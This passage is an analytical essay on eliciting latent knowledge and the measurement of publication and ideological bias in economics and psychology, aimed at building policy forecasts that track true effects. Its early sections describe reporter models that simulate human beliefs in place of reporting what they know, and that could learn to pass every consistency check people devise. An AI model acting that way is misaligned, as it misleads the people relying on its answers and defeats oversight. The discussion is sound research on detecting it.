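### A reporter that reasons better than the experts

The first human simulator copies human reasoning, including its oversights, so a developer might detect it by having better-informed people write the labels. Christiano and colleagues consider having the vault's operator write them. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and attacks through one of them. An observer happens to check three others, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the camera is sound. A reporter that copies the observer then gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

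Their revised counterexample is a reporter that still reasons with human concepts, but does the best inference it can with them. It therefore checks all hundred weaknesses and doesn't copy anyone's mistakes. It matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It fails only when an attack depends on something missing from human concepts, such as a physical principle that lets a thief corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocent to people.

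Better science would add to those concepts, and AI assistants could speed it up. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict data may uncover regularities more efficiently than any research that people can follow. The predictor could then still predict better than even the best-assisted human judge.

In policy research, the equivalent of the operator is the team that ran a trial and knows which applicants dropped out and which records were unreliable. If a developer takes labels from such teams, a model will do badly by imitating a typical economist and well by applying economists' methods flawlessly. A model that does the latter would find errors that referees miss and would probably outperform any individual economist, but it will still answer three if the methods leave out displacement. Beating experts on questions that experts can check is therefore poor evidence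 that a model has an independent estimate of the effect.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an online essay on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), similarly argues that the human simulator's fault is that the reporter reasons for itself instead of consulting the predictor, and that reasoning learned from human-level questions won't be good enough for harder ones. The essay doesn't attribute the fault to a desire to please people, but it accepts that the more human biases show in the training data, the more likely a model is to learn to predict what people think. Policy verdicts often contain such biases, so a model trained on them could be unable to find a policy's effect and also be rewarded for imitating the field's errors.

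### Proposals to penalise simulation

If the labels can't distinguish simulators from translators, a developer can add a penalty for something only simulators do. Christiano and colleagues first consider penalising complexity, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, and if the predictor is large and its concepts are strange, the dictionary could be more complex than a model of a person. The same objection applies to a penalty on computing time, though they consider it more promising because a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made.

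Simplicity seems likely to favour the simulator on policy questions too. The simulator can use a short rule such as "trials of this kind find about three points", while the total effect of a subsidy depends on which jobs thousands of people take and who would otherwise have had them.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other people to try. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some entrants proposed to penalise simulation directly. In one version, a second model uses the reporter's activations (the numbers a network computes between its input and its output) to predict how people will behave. The more the activations help, the larger the reporter's penalty. Other versions measure how much the reporter would have to be altered to predict people well, or look for structural similarities between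 the reporter and a known model of human behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator could be scrambled, so that it still gives a human's answers but no other model can easily adapt its workings to predict people in other ways. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even a scrambled simulator is simpler than a translator, and training could still find it. The reply doesn't show that ordinary training tends to produce scrambled simulators.

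On policy questions, a crude penalty of this kind would also punish the direct translator, because experts are often right and a good estimate of the effect therefore helps predict what they will say. The proposals need a way to test for predicting people separately from answering correctly, such as testing whether the model predicts how unsure people are. A developer who also wants forecasts of the field's conclusions would have to get them from another model.

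Other entrants wanted to reward reporters for distinguishing situations that look alike. For example, trials in two labour markets might produce identical published results even though trainees displace other jobseekers in only one of them. A simulator would give the same answer for both markets, while a translator would give different ones. But a reporter can also earn this reward by picking at random among the possibilities that the published results allow, which varies its answers without making them more accurate.

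The proposal closest to forecasting a field's future view is to train a model on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. For policy, the judgements might be economists' conclusions about the same programmes in 1990, 2005 and 2020, and the hoped-for limit is something like Peirce's final opinion. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may instead learn to simulate some later evaluator, better than all those in the training data but still wrong about some things. Labelling each judgement with its date forces the model to reproduce the errors of each period, so it can't simulate the same evaluator for every date. But the model then learns to predict what economists conclude at a given date, and even for a very distant date, its prediction is still about their conclusions rather than the programme's effect.

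The problem may still be solvable. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

### Looking for the truth inside a model

Researchers can also try to bypass a model's answers by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. The same ambiguity applies, because a probe trained only on statements where truth and common belief agree may have learned to detect either one.

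A test of the probe has to include statements on which common belief and the truth differ, and report those results separately. Suppose common belief is right about 900 of 1,000 test statements. A probe that tracks only belief scores 90 per cent, and so does a probe that tracks truth but makes random errors a tenth of the time. But on the 100 statements where belief is wrong, the first probe gets none right and the second gets about 90.

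Popular misconceptions are the easiest source of such statements, but they aren't enough to separate specialist opinion from truth. Specialists have published corrections of the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, and a language model's training data probably includes them. A probe that classifies the myth as false may be tracking specialist opinion, which is what a consensus forecaster predicts. Separating the two requires claims that specialists still had wrong when the training data ended and that better evidence has since settled, and few policy claims meet both conditions.

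A successful probe would show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it in its answers. A failed probe is harder to interpret, since the model may hold the information in a form that a small classifier can't detect.

### Asking for both forecasts

An easier approach is to ask the model both what the field will conclude and what the effect is. If it answers three points to the first question and two to the second, it at least distinguishes them, but the gap doesn't show that two is its own estimate. A model that has read McKenzie's published concern about displacement could be giving a sceptical economist's answer. And if the developer has trained the model on "effect" questions labelled with expert verdicts, the second answer is also a forecast of a verdict.

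It is also ambiguous when a model gives the same answer for an effect and for what researchers report about it. The model may have considered bias in the field and expect none on this question, or it may never have distinguished the two.

A sharper test is to change the evaluation but not the policy. Suppose a lottery decides whether the researchers will count the jobseekers whom trainees displace, and the developer tells the model only the result of the lottery. If the researchers will count them, the model's forecast of the published figure should fall from three to two. Its answer about the effect should be two either way, because the choice of method doesn't change how many people find work. If its answer about the effect also changes with the lottery result, the model is forecasting the published figure in response to both questions.

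Christiano and colleagues discuss similar consistency checks, such as comparing two nearly identical situations in which tampering is obvious in only one. They warn that a reporter could learn to look consistent on every check that people can apply. We therefore learn a good deal about a model's answers if it fails the lottery test, but if it passes, it may have learned only that methods shouldn't affect effects.

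A minister cares most about whether the gap is accurate. Suppose researchers later measure the effects of twenty policies by a better method, and the gaps the model stated predict the size and direction of the field's errors. It would then hardly matter whether the model had formed its own estimate or simulated an unusually perceptive sceptic. But this would again be success on policies that can be checked, and the minister would have to hope that it carried over to policies that nobody can measure better.

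### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules favour the effect forecaster, at least when the question is about an effect. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and it calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

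Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic asks it to be wary of promoting its own views, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to help people reason for themselves. So Claude would probably tell the minister that the subsidy has a 50 per cent chance of clearing the bar, and explain why the published estimates are likely to look better.

The constitution also allows answers within a framework that is clear from context. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot. Similarly, a model can report what the literature finds without endorsing the number, if the minister asked about the literature. If she asked about the effect and the model knowingly gave her the 81 per cent for the meta-analysis, it would create a false impression, which the constitution forbids. But a consensus forecaster with no separate estimate of the effect might give 81 per cent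 sincerely. It would not break any rule against deception, but it would still be badly calibrated about the effect.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganised the text around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". That is a standard for reporting knowledge, and doesn't by itself settle how much weight a model should give to expert opinion in forming that knowledge.

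The change from the previous version seems modest. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them philosophically and practically similar. The earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) already listed expressing uncertainty and giving users the information to make their own decisions as ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes.

Such documents state intentions, and the web edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text. The constitution covers only general-access models, since some specialised models don't fully fit it, and a forecasting model built for a government might be one of those. Even where the constitution's rules apply, a developer who scores answers against expert verdicts will undermine those rules on the questions that experts get wrong.

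## Comparisons of research syntheses with better estimates

To measure field bias, researchers need a second estimate of the same effect that avoids whatever distorted the first. Psychologists can get one by repeating a well-known experiment in many laboratories at once. Economists can seldom do that, so they usually compare the most precise studies of a question with all the others. The published averages were about three times as large as the second estimates in the main psychology comparison and typically about twice as large in economics, though researchers dispute how much of the gap is error.

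### Fifteen psychological effects, measured twice

In a multi-laboratory replication, many laboratories run the same experiment from a shared protocol. They register their analysis in advance and publish whatever they find, which leaves little room for publication selection. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) found 15 psychological effects that had both a replication of this kind and a meta-analysis. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect in 12 of the 15 pairs, whereas chance errors would have fallen in both directions. On average, the meta-analytic estimates were nearly three times as large as the replication estimates.

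Kvarven and colleagues also tried three standard corrections for publication selection. The corrected estimates were still well above the replication estimates, so they concluded that the corrections don't work. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* interprets the same data more favorably, because the corrections did reduce the overestimates. Both interpretations can be right, since a correction can reduce an overestimate without eliminating it.

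The fullest reply came from Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*. They found that effects with larger estimates in the meta-analyses also tended to be larger in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72 (95 per cent interval 0.32 to 0.90). A model that had learned to predict these meta-analyses would therefore rank the 15 effects by size in roughly the right order.

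The line that Lewis and colleagues fitted through the 15 pairs is

replication = 0.80 × meta-analysis − 0.18,

with effects in standard deviations, so that 0.30 means the average treated person scores 0.30 standard deviations above the average untreated one. The line turns a meta-analytic estimate of 0.30 into 0.06, and one of 0.60 into 0.30. The gaps are 0.24 and 0.30, so the bias looks more like a fixed amount than a fixed multiple. A fixed bias would be the easier kind to correct, but 15 points can't settle the matter.

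### What the known explanations leave over

Lewis and colleagues then tested two explanations for the gap. One is that true effects vary between studies, so a replication could find a smaller effect without contradicting the literature. They estimated the spread of true effects behind each meta-analysis, after removing the variation expected from chance. In the median case, 20 per cent of those effects were no larger than the replication's average. The figure would be about 50 per cent if the two methods agreed, so variation between studies explains only part of the gap.

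The other explanation is publication selection. Lewis and colleagues assumed the worst case rather than estimating how strong the selection was. They treated every statistically significant result in the expected direction as published only because it was significant, excluded those results, and averaged the rest. In the 13 meta-analyses where this was possible and the original average exceeded the replication's estimate, the mean estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17. In 8 of the 13, the reduced estimate was still larger than the replication's.

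That is strong evidence, but not proof, that selection for significance isn't the full explanation, because the test assumes that selection depends only on whether a result is significant and positive. If researchers also publish weak positive results but leave out those in the wrong direction, the remnant is inflated too.

The remaining explanations concern the replications. Researchers often adapt their materials to the people they study, but laboratories in a joint project usually all use the same ones. One of the 15 effects is that imagining a friendly meeting with someone from another social group makes people more willing to have one. In the original study, British students imagined meeting British Muslims, and researchers in the meta-analyzed studies chose groups to suit their own settings. In the replication, however, 34 of 35 sites used Muslims, although the sites were in nine countries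 where prejudice against Muslims probably differs. Lewis and colleagues, who have taken part in such projects, also suspect that laboratories with less at stake may put less effort into making an experiment work.

Small differences in procedure can greatly change the size of an effect. For example, Lewis and Frank repeated an experiment on how people learn categories and got an effect of 0.17, against 1.49 in the original. After four further attempts, each removing minor differences from the original procedure, the effect was 0.71. Compared with that last figure, a developer would have underestimated the effect of the experiment as originally designed by a factor of four if they had taken the first replication as the truth, or overestimated it by a factor of two if they had trusted the original result.

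So "three times too large" is probably an upper bound on the bias in these literatures. Some of the gap is error, and some may be a real difference between an experiment that its designers tailored to their subjects and a standard version run by other researchers. That real difference also matters for policy, because a government programme usually resembles the standard version.

### Predicting a replication from the literature

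Li and colleagues asked what someone with only the published meta-analysis should have predicted for two replication projects by ManyBabies, a consortium of infant-research laboratories. The replications were already finished, but the first author worked without seeing their estimates.

The first project tested whether infants prefer the high-pitched, exaggerated speech that adults use with babies. The published estimates averaged 0.69, while the replication's pooled effect was 0.35 in an earlier analysis. A forecast based on the plain average was too high for 89.4 per cent of the replication estimates. Li and colleagues then assumed that significant positive results had been 4.7 times as likely to be published as other results, and gave each of the other results 4.7 times as much weight to compensate. The corrected forecast was too high for 52.9 per cent of the estimates, close to the 50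 per cent expected from an unbiased forecast, and the average overshoot fell from 0.36 to 0.06.

This success depended on knowing roughly how severe the selection was. A standard method that infers the severity from the meta-analysis itself moved the estimate the wrong way, from 0.69 to 0.92. The figure of 4.7 came from a database of meta-analyses in developmental psychology, and Li and colleagues note that the earlier finding of severe selection in that field was based on only five of those meta-analyses.

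In the second project, on whether infants prefer characters who help others to those who hinder them, the same correction cut the average overshoot only from 0.30 to 0.24. The published studies showed less sign of selection here, and the replication results varied between laboratories for reasons that nobody had measured.

The largest recent check of social science, a programme called SCORE, is broader but less directly about meta-analyses. It assessed 3,900 published claims and tested a subset of them. According to Li and colleagues' summary of its 2026 results, half of the well-powered replications reproduced the original significant finding, typically with a much smaller effect, and only about a third of claims held up across independent reanalyses of the data.

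### Economics: the precise studies against the rest

Nobody can rerun a currency union in 35 countries to get a better estimate of its effects, so Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2017), in *The Power of Bias in Economics Research*, looked for better estimates within the existing literature. They gathered 159 economic meta-analyses containing 64,076 estimates from more than 6,700 studies, and compared the average of all estimates in each literature with the average of the precise ones.

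A study counts as precise enough if it would have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, which requires a standard error below the effect divided by 2.8. (The 2.8 is the 1.96 standard errors an estimate must lie from zero to be significant, plus another 0.84 to give the 80 per cent chance.) Since the true effect is unknown, Ioannidis and colleagues substituted a weighted average of the whole literature. In half of the literatures, nearly 90 per cent of the results were not precise enough.

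Nearly 80 per cent of the reported effects were exaggerated by this standard, typically by a factor of two, and a third by a factor of four or more. The working-paper version, *The power of bias in economics research* (Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2016), makes the comparison in 128 literatures, because the other 31 contained no adequately powered study. In 17 per cent of the 128, the precise studies gave a larger effect than the average, though usually only slightly.

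In one meta-analysis of the minimum wage, the 1,474 estimates have an average elasticity of −0.19, meaning that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduces employment by 1.9 per cent. The 60 adequately powered estimates average −0.011, which implies a loss of about 0.1 per cent. The full average is 17 times as large, but ratios become very large whenever the better estimate is near zero. The difference between the two losses, 1.8 per cent of employment, is therefore more useful to a minister than the ratio.

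Ioannidis and colleagues regard their benchmark as conservative, because selection will have somewhat inflated the precise studies too. A second method, a regression correction, gave almost the same answers across the 128 literatures. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because both methods rely on the same precise studies, which can still be wrong. In the literature on foreign aid and investment, restricting the average to precise estimates raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.55. The increase came from three estimates in a single study, which Ioannidis and colleagues think was probably misspecified.

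Replications of single experiments give some independent support for the factor of two. *Practical Significance, Meta-Analysis and the Credibility of Economics* (Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2019) cites two projects, one that repeated 100 psychology experiments and another that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. Effects shrank by about half in both projects.

### Conventional wisdom and 24 meta-analyses

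A model trained on economists' conclusions may learn what they generally believe rather than the average of their estimates. *Conventional Wisdom, Meta-Analysis, and Research Revision in Economics* (Gechert, Mey and colleagues, 2024) compared bias-corrected results from 24 influential meta-analyses with three measures of that belief: an influential study or review, an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, and the simple average of the estimates in the meta-analysis.

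On average, the corrected effects were 61 per cent smaller than those in the influential study, 53 per cent smaller than GPT-4's answer and 46 per cent smaller than the simple average. Some of the cases directly concern policies.

| Effect | Influential study or review | GPT-4 | Simple average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage on employment (elasticity) | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
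| Job programmes on long-run labour market outcomes | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Currency union on trade (log points) | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Tax cuts on GDP (multiplier) | 2.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| A year of schooling on earnings | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The row on job programmes bears on the minister's question. It comes from a 2019 meta-analysis of 57 studies, which found significant publication selection. Correcting for it removed most of the effect. Card and colleagues had found no significant sign of selection in 207 studies of much the same kind of policy.

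GPT-4 is now an old model, and the prompt limits what we can conclude from its answers. Gechert and colleagues told it to answer as an expert economist, using the literature up to the year of each meta-analysis, and to "rigorously summarize the conventional wisdom". This asked for the consensus, and on average GPT-4's answers were close to it. We don't know whether it would have given different numbers if asked for its best estimate of each effect. It also didn't always follow the influential review. For tax cuts, its answer was 0.65, close to the corrected estimate of 0.61 and far from the review's 2.50.

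The way Gechert and colleagues chose the 24 meta-analyses probably makes the typical revision look larger than it is across economics. They began with highly cited meta-analyses and added others, about a third of the final list, that specialists had named as overturning conventional wisdom. The revisions were similar for both groups, but surprising results also tend to attract citations. A meta-analysis also had to report a corrected figure to be included, which favours topics where somebody already suspected a problem.

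### Reading the effect off a regression line

Selection for significance inflates estimates from small studies the most, because only their largest estimates are significant. Most of these corrected figures rely on some version of a method that measures how estimates vary with study size and extrapolates to a hypothetical study so large that it has no sampling error.

The analyst first records each study's estimate and its standard error. The next step is to fit a line,

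estimate = *a* + *k* × standard error + noise,

giving more weight to precise studies. The slope *k* measures how quickly estimates grow as studies become less precise, and a slope clearly different from zero is taken as a sign of selection. The intercept *a* is the estimate the line predicts when the standard error is zero. The analyst reads it as the corrected effect.

A hypothetical example shows why this can work. Suppose researchers run equal numbers of studies with standard errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and journals publish only significant positive results.

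| Standard error | Average printed estimate if the true effect is 0 | Average printed estimate if the true effect is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

When the true effect is zero, the published estimates average 0.27. But each estimate is about 2.3 times its standard error, so a plot of the estimates against their standard errors is a straight line through the origin. Its intercept is therefore exactly zero, which is the true effect.

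When the true effect is 0.20, the relationship between the estimates and their standard errors is curved. Nearly all of the most precise studies reach significance, so selection hardly changes their average, but the small studies' estimates are still heavily inflated. A straight line fitted to this curve has an intercept of 0.11, which is too low. Stanley and Doucouliagos recommend replacing the standard error with its square when there is evidence of a real effect, because the resulting curve is flat where the standard error is near zero. In the example, this gives an intercept of 0.18. The usual procedure, PET-PEESE, first tests whether the straight line's intercept differs from zero and uses the squared standard error only if it does.

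The method assumes that selection causes the link between effect size and precision, but the link can have other causes. A small pilot may have a larger effect than a national programme because it offers more intensive training, and the regression would then remove a real difference. The method also needs a good number of studies with a wide range of precision, including some very precise ones, or the intercept extrapolates beyond the data. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* pools nine experiments on how religious thoughts affect giving in a money-sharing game. Their average effect was 0.21, and another correction gave 0.09. The regression's intercept was −0.45, a sizeable negative effect that is hard to believe given the positive average.

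In the typical economics literature, 93 per cent of the variation in estimates comes from differences between studies rather than sampling error. Stanley and Doucouliagos simulated literatures like these and found that ordinary averages often indicated effects that didn't exist. Regression corrections did better, particularly when the analyst added variables for differences in method and tested whether an effect was large enough to matter instead of whether it was statistically significant.

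### Currency unions: one literature, several answers

Estimates of how currency unions affect trade can depend heavily on the choice of correction. Thirty-four studies had produced 754 estimates of how much more two countries trade when they share a currency. Doucouliagos and Stanley (2008), in *Theory Competition and Selectivity*, report that the simple average implies a rise of 136 per cent. On a plot of estimates against precision, most of the low estimates that should balance the high ones were missing. The regression correction reduced the estimated rise to 1.2 per cent.

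A British government deciding whether to join the euro would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two figures. But 1.2 per cent is only one of the corrected figures. Rose and Stanley (2005), who assembled the 754 estimates, concluded in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Common Currencies on International Trade* that a common currency raises trade by between 30 and 90 per cent, and firmly rejected the hypothesis of no effect. Gechert and colleagues take 0.39 log points, or about 48 per cent, as the corrected figure from that work.

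The 1.2 per cent comes from the simplest version of the regression, which doesn't allow for differences in method between studies, and Doucouliagos and Stanley acknowledge that a full analysis is more complicated. The straight line also tends to underestimate the effect when the true effect is well above zero, as in the invented literature. The data give good reason to think that 136 per cent is far too high, but not to prefer 1.2 per cent to 48. If a developer asked whether a common currency raises trade by more than 20 per cent, the label would depend on which of these two defensible corrections was used.

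In some literatures, the average estimate is nearly the same before and after correction for publication bias, so forecasters don't need to choose between the two. Economists disagree about whether trade unions raise or lower productivity, and journals publish results on both sides. Doucouliagos and Stanley found that the average correlation between unions and productivity was 0.021 before correction and −0.016 after it, both practically zero.

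### Nudging

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. Examples include a reminder letter and a form with the recommended option already ticked. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. The British government set up a Behavioural Insights Team in 2010, and many other governments later set up their own "nudge units". Nudges are cheap, and the published experiments appeared to show large effects.

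In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 400 estimates from over 200 studies. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, which would be large for something as cheap as a letter. They reported signs of moderate publication bias but concluded that nudges work across many kinds of behaviour.

Later that year Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined many models of how publication bias might have operated, including regressions of the kind described above, and gave more weight to those that fitted the data better. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.14. They allowed that some nudges might still work, because the effects varied so much.

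The dispute had been between competing sets of assumptions, but *RCTs to Scale* (Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, 2022) used a record free of selection. It compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which covered 23 million people. Because the nudge units' record included every trial, it didn't depend on which ones a journal would have wanted.

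Nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 per cent of the difference. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges, such as their subject and psychological mechanism.

Judging by the government figures, about 17 per cent of people took up the behaviour without a nudge. From that baseline, an increase of 1.4 percentage points is roughly 0.04 or 0.05 standard deviations, which is very close to the reanalysis estimate and about a tenth of the original pooled estimate. Two quite different methods gave similar estimates, so the nudge case is more convincing than the currency-union one. The similarity could still be partly luck, since the two sets of nudges were different.

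In 2021, a forecaster should have predicted an effect of about 0.4 if asked what the next big meta-analysis of nudges would report, but about a tenth of that if asked what nudges achieve when governments use them. "Nudges don't work" would still have been a poor summary of the better evidence, because the 1.4-point effect was highly significant and a letter that persuades one or two more people in every hundred can easily be worth the postage.

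### What inflation does to a yes-or-no question

Suppose a developer asks whether a policy's effect exceeds 0.2 standard deviations, the usual benchmark for a small effect, and labels the answer "yes" because a meta-analysis has a pooled estimate of 0.30. If the literature is inflated threefold, as in the psychology comparison, the effect is 0.10 and the right answer is no. The answer is still no if the inflation is twofold, the typical figure in economics, which makes the effect 0.15. The label is wrong whenever the estimate is inflated by a factor of more than 1.5.

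Suppose a forecaster expects the meta-analysis to report 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but thinks the true effect is around 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If both distributions are normal, she gives a 98 per cent chance that the pooled estimate exceeds 0.2 and a 16 per cent chance that the true effect does. Answering 98 per cent when asked about the true effect would add about 0.67 to her expected Brier score.

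If the pooled estimate is inflated threefold and the threshold is 0.2, the label is wrong only when the pooled estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside that range, the pooled estimate and the true effect are on the same side of the threshold. If the bias follows the line that Lewis and colleagues fitted, the range ends at about 0.48 instead. A developer can therefore reduce the number of wrong labels by choosing questions on which the pooled estimate is far from the threshold, although forecasts are often unnecessary for those questions.

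Shrinking an estimate can change the verdict on whether an effect is positive, even though it doesn't change the estimate's sign, because such verdicts usually depend on statistical significance. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)*, a study of meta-analyses in ecology and evolutionary biology, found that correcting for publication bias made 33 of 50 significant pooled effects non-significant. About two-thirds of the labels reading "yes, there is an effect" would therefore have changed to "no clear evidence".

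### Errors that better estimates share

Correcting for publication selection does not by itself remove field bias. The regression's intercept estimates what an infinitely large study would find using the existing studies' methods, so in the job-training example it would still leave out displacement.

Repeating the trial in 35 cities would have the same fault if every team compared trainees only with untrained applicants. The replications would produce similar results, and a developer who used them to measure field bias would conclude that the literature was nearly right. Measuring displacement requires a different design. For example, researchers could offer the training to a large share of jobseekers in some towns and a small share in others, then compare employment between the two sets of towns among people who were never offered a place.

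## Studies of how researchers reach and change their views

Publication selection greatly inflated published estimates for currency unions but hardly affected those for trade unions and productivity. A developer choosing policy questions for an answer key can treat agreement among economists about the theory as a warning sign that a literature is badly inflated. The politics of a question may be another sign, though researchers dispute the evidence for that.

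### Where theory permits only one answer

Doucouliagos and Stanley think that much selection happens before a paper reaches a journal. Researchers often analyse their data until they get a result they believe, and what they believe depends partly on accepted theory. An economist who finds that households use more water when its price rises will suspect a mistake and try another model, but one who finds that they use less will probably stop there. Referees and editors are also harder on results that contradict accepted theory, so it takes more work to publish them.

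Researchers who study trade unions have less reason to keep searching for a different result. Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued that unions can raise productivity, while neoclassical economists expect unions to lower it, so either finding has respectable theoretical support. Similarly, in research on economic growth, a finding that democracy slows growth is easier to publish than a finding that economic freedom does, because some theorists predict the first, while theorists agree that economic freedom should help growth.

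Doucouliagos and Stanley tested for selective reporting in 65 economic literatures containing about 2,000 studies, and a later version of their paper covers 87. They measured it by the slope *k* in the regression correction. Selective reporting was common, but milder where economic theory was compatible with a wider range of results.

Economists agree, largely on theoretical grounds, that demand for water falls when its price rises, and that it falls by proportionally less than the price rises. The published elasticities average −0.39, but the corrected figure is −0.082 and the most precise estimates lie near −0.10. A city that trusted the published average would expect a 10 per cent price increase to reduce water use by about 4 per cent, but the reduction would probably be about 1 per cent. A forecaster who relied on the consensus would do well if asked whether consumption will fall, but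 badly if asked whether it will fall by more than 2 per cent.

The comparison between literatures doesn't prove that rival theories reduce selection, because causation could run the other way. If an effect is close to zero, studies will produce both positive and negative estimates, so two schools can each keep finding support for decades.

The effect of a dispute on published estimates also depends on which results it makes publishable. Suppose the true effect is positive and equal to one standard error of a typical study. If journals print only significant positive results, the printed estimates average about 2.5 times the true effect. Printing significant negative results as well barely changes this average, because fewer than one study in 600 would find one. The average falls substantially only if journals also print insignificant results, which they are more likely to do when one side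 argues that there is no effect, as in the dispute over the minimum wage.

This is a problem for anyone who uses consensus as an answer key. Open dispute keeps contrary results in print, which makes the average of the literature more accurate but also stops economists from reaching a majority view. Where economists agreed on the theory from the start, they reach a majority view early, but it rests on a literature with stronger selection of results for publication. A developer who keeps only the questions with a clear majority will therefore tend to discard literatures like the one on unions and keep those like the one on water.

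Agreement can also come from overwhelming evidence, so discarding every settled question would be a mistake. A better precaution is to score numerical forecasts against pooled estimates, which also exist for disputed questions, instead of waiting for a majority to form.

### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Political preferences could influence research through the same habit of stopping at a believable result. A researcher who favours immigration may be quicker to accept an estimate that reflects well on it. Honeycutt and Jussim (2020), in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*, summarise a review by Clark and Winegard, who argue that the field exaggerates effects favourable to liberal positions, ignores plausible alternative explanations and is more sceptical of data that challenge liberal views. Because a review of this kind collects examples, it can make a convincing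 case that the problem exists but gives little idea of how much it changes a typical estimate.

In 2018 Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke invited researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes, and 158 researchers in 71 teams submitted results. Before any analysis, the participants were asked whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Every team then received the same attitude surveys and immigration statistics. The teams first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it however they thought best.

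The teams estimated 1,253 regression models of how support for government programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. A tenth of the estimates were below −0.071, a fall in support of more than seven points, and a tenth were above 0.052, a rise of more than five. Because the teams all had the same data, these differences came from their choices about how to analyse it.

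In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used the participants' answers to test whether politics influenced those choices. They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. The groups' raw averages were similar, at 0.014, −0.008 and −0.019 respectively. But after adjusting for team size, experience, statistical skill and academic discipline, they found a gap of 0.085 (standard error 0.031) between the pro- and anti-immigration teams.

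Five choices together accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. They included whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by net arrivals per year, and which countries and survey years to use. The original experimenters had concluded that researchers' characteristics didn't explain the spread of results, but their regression held such choices constant. Borjas and Breznau reply that politics would affect results through these choices, so holding them constant hides its influence, which seems right as a point of method.

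Their own adjustment for discipline is more questionable. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. The adjustment gives each category of team its own baseline. When a category contains only one team, the baseline absorbs that team's average, so the team has no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. This effectively excluded four teams, along with 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include them, the association was no longer statistically significant. It was also indistinguishable from zero when they used the outcome measure and weights from the original experiment.

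Auspurg and Brüderl also object that the gap becomes large only after adjusting for discipline, as the online essay *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains. Such an adjustment can legitimately reveal a hidden difference. For example, if sociologists were more favourable to immigration than other researchers, but had also learned to use models that give lower estimates, a raw comparison would hide an ideological difference among sociologists. But researchers who make the adjustment need to give a reason for expecting such a pattern, and the critics think Borjas and Breznau never did.

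Borjas and Breznau report that ideology was significant at the 10 per cent level in 88 per cent of 883 models, while Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant association in 81 of 84. Neither count does much to resolve the disagreement, because most of each side's models share the choices that the other side disputes.

In the preprint *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Breznau and Borjas deny that they made a coding error and see no new evidence that would change their conclusions. They also suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl may be biased themselves, because the two have checked more than ten studies and found every one fragile. But Auspurg and Brüderl might choose studies they already have reason to doubt, and their record has no bearing on whether four teams should count.

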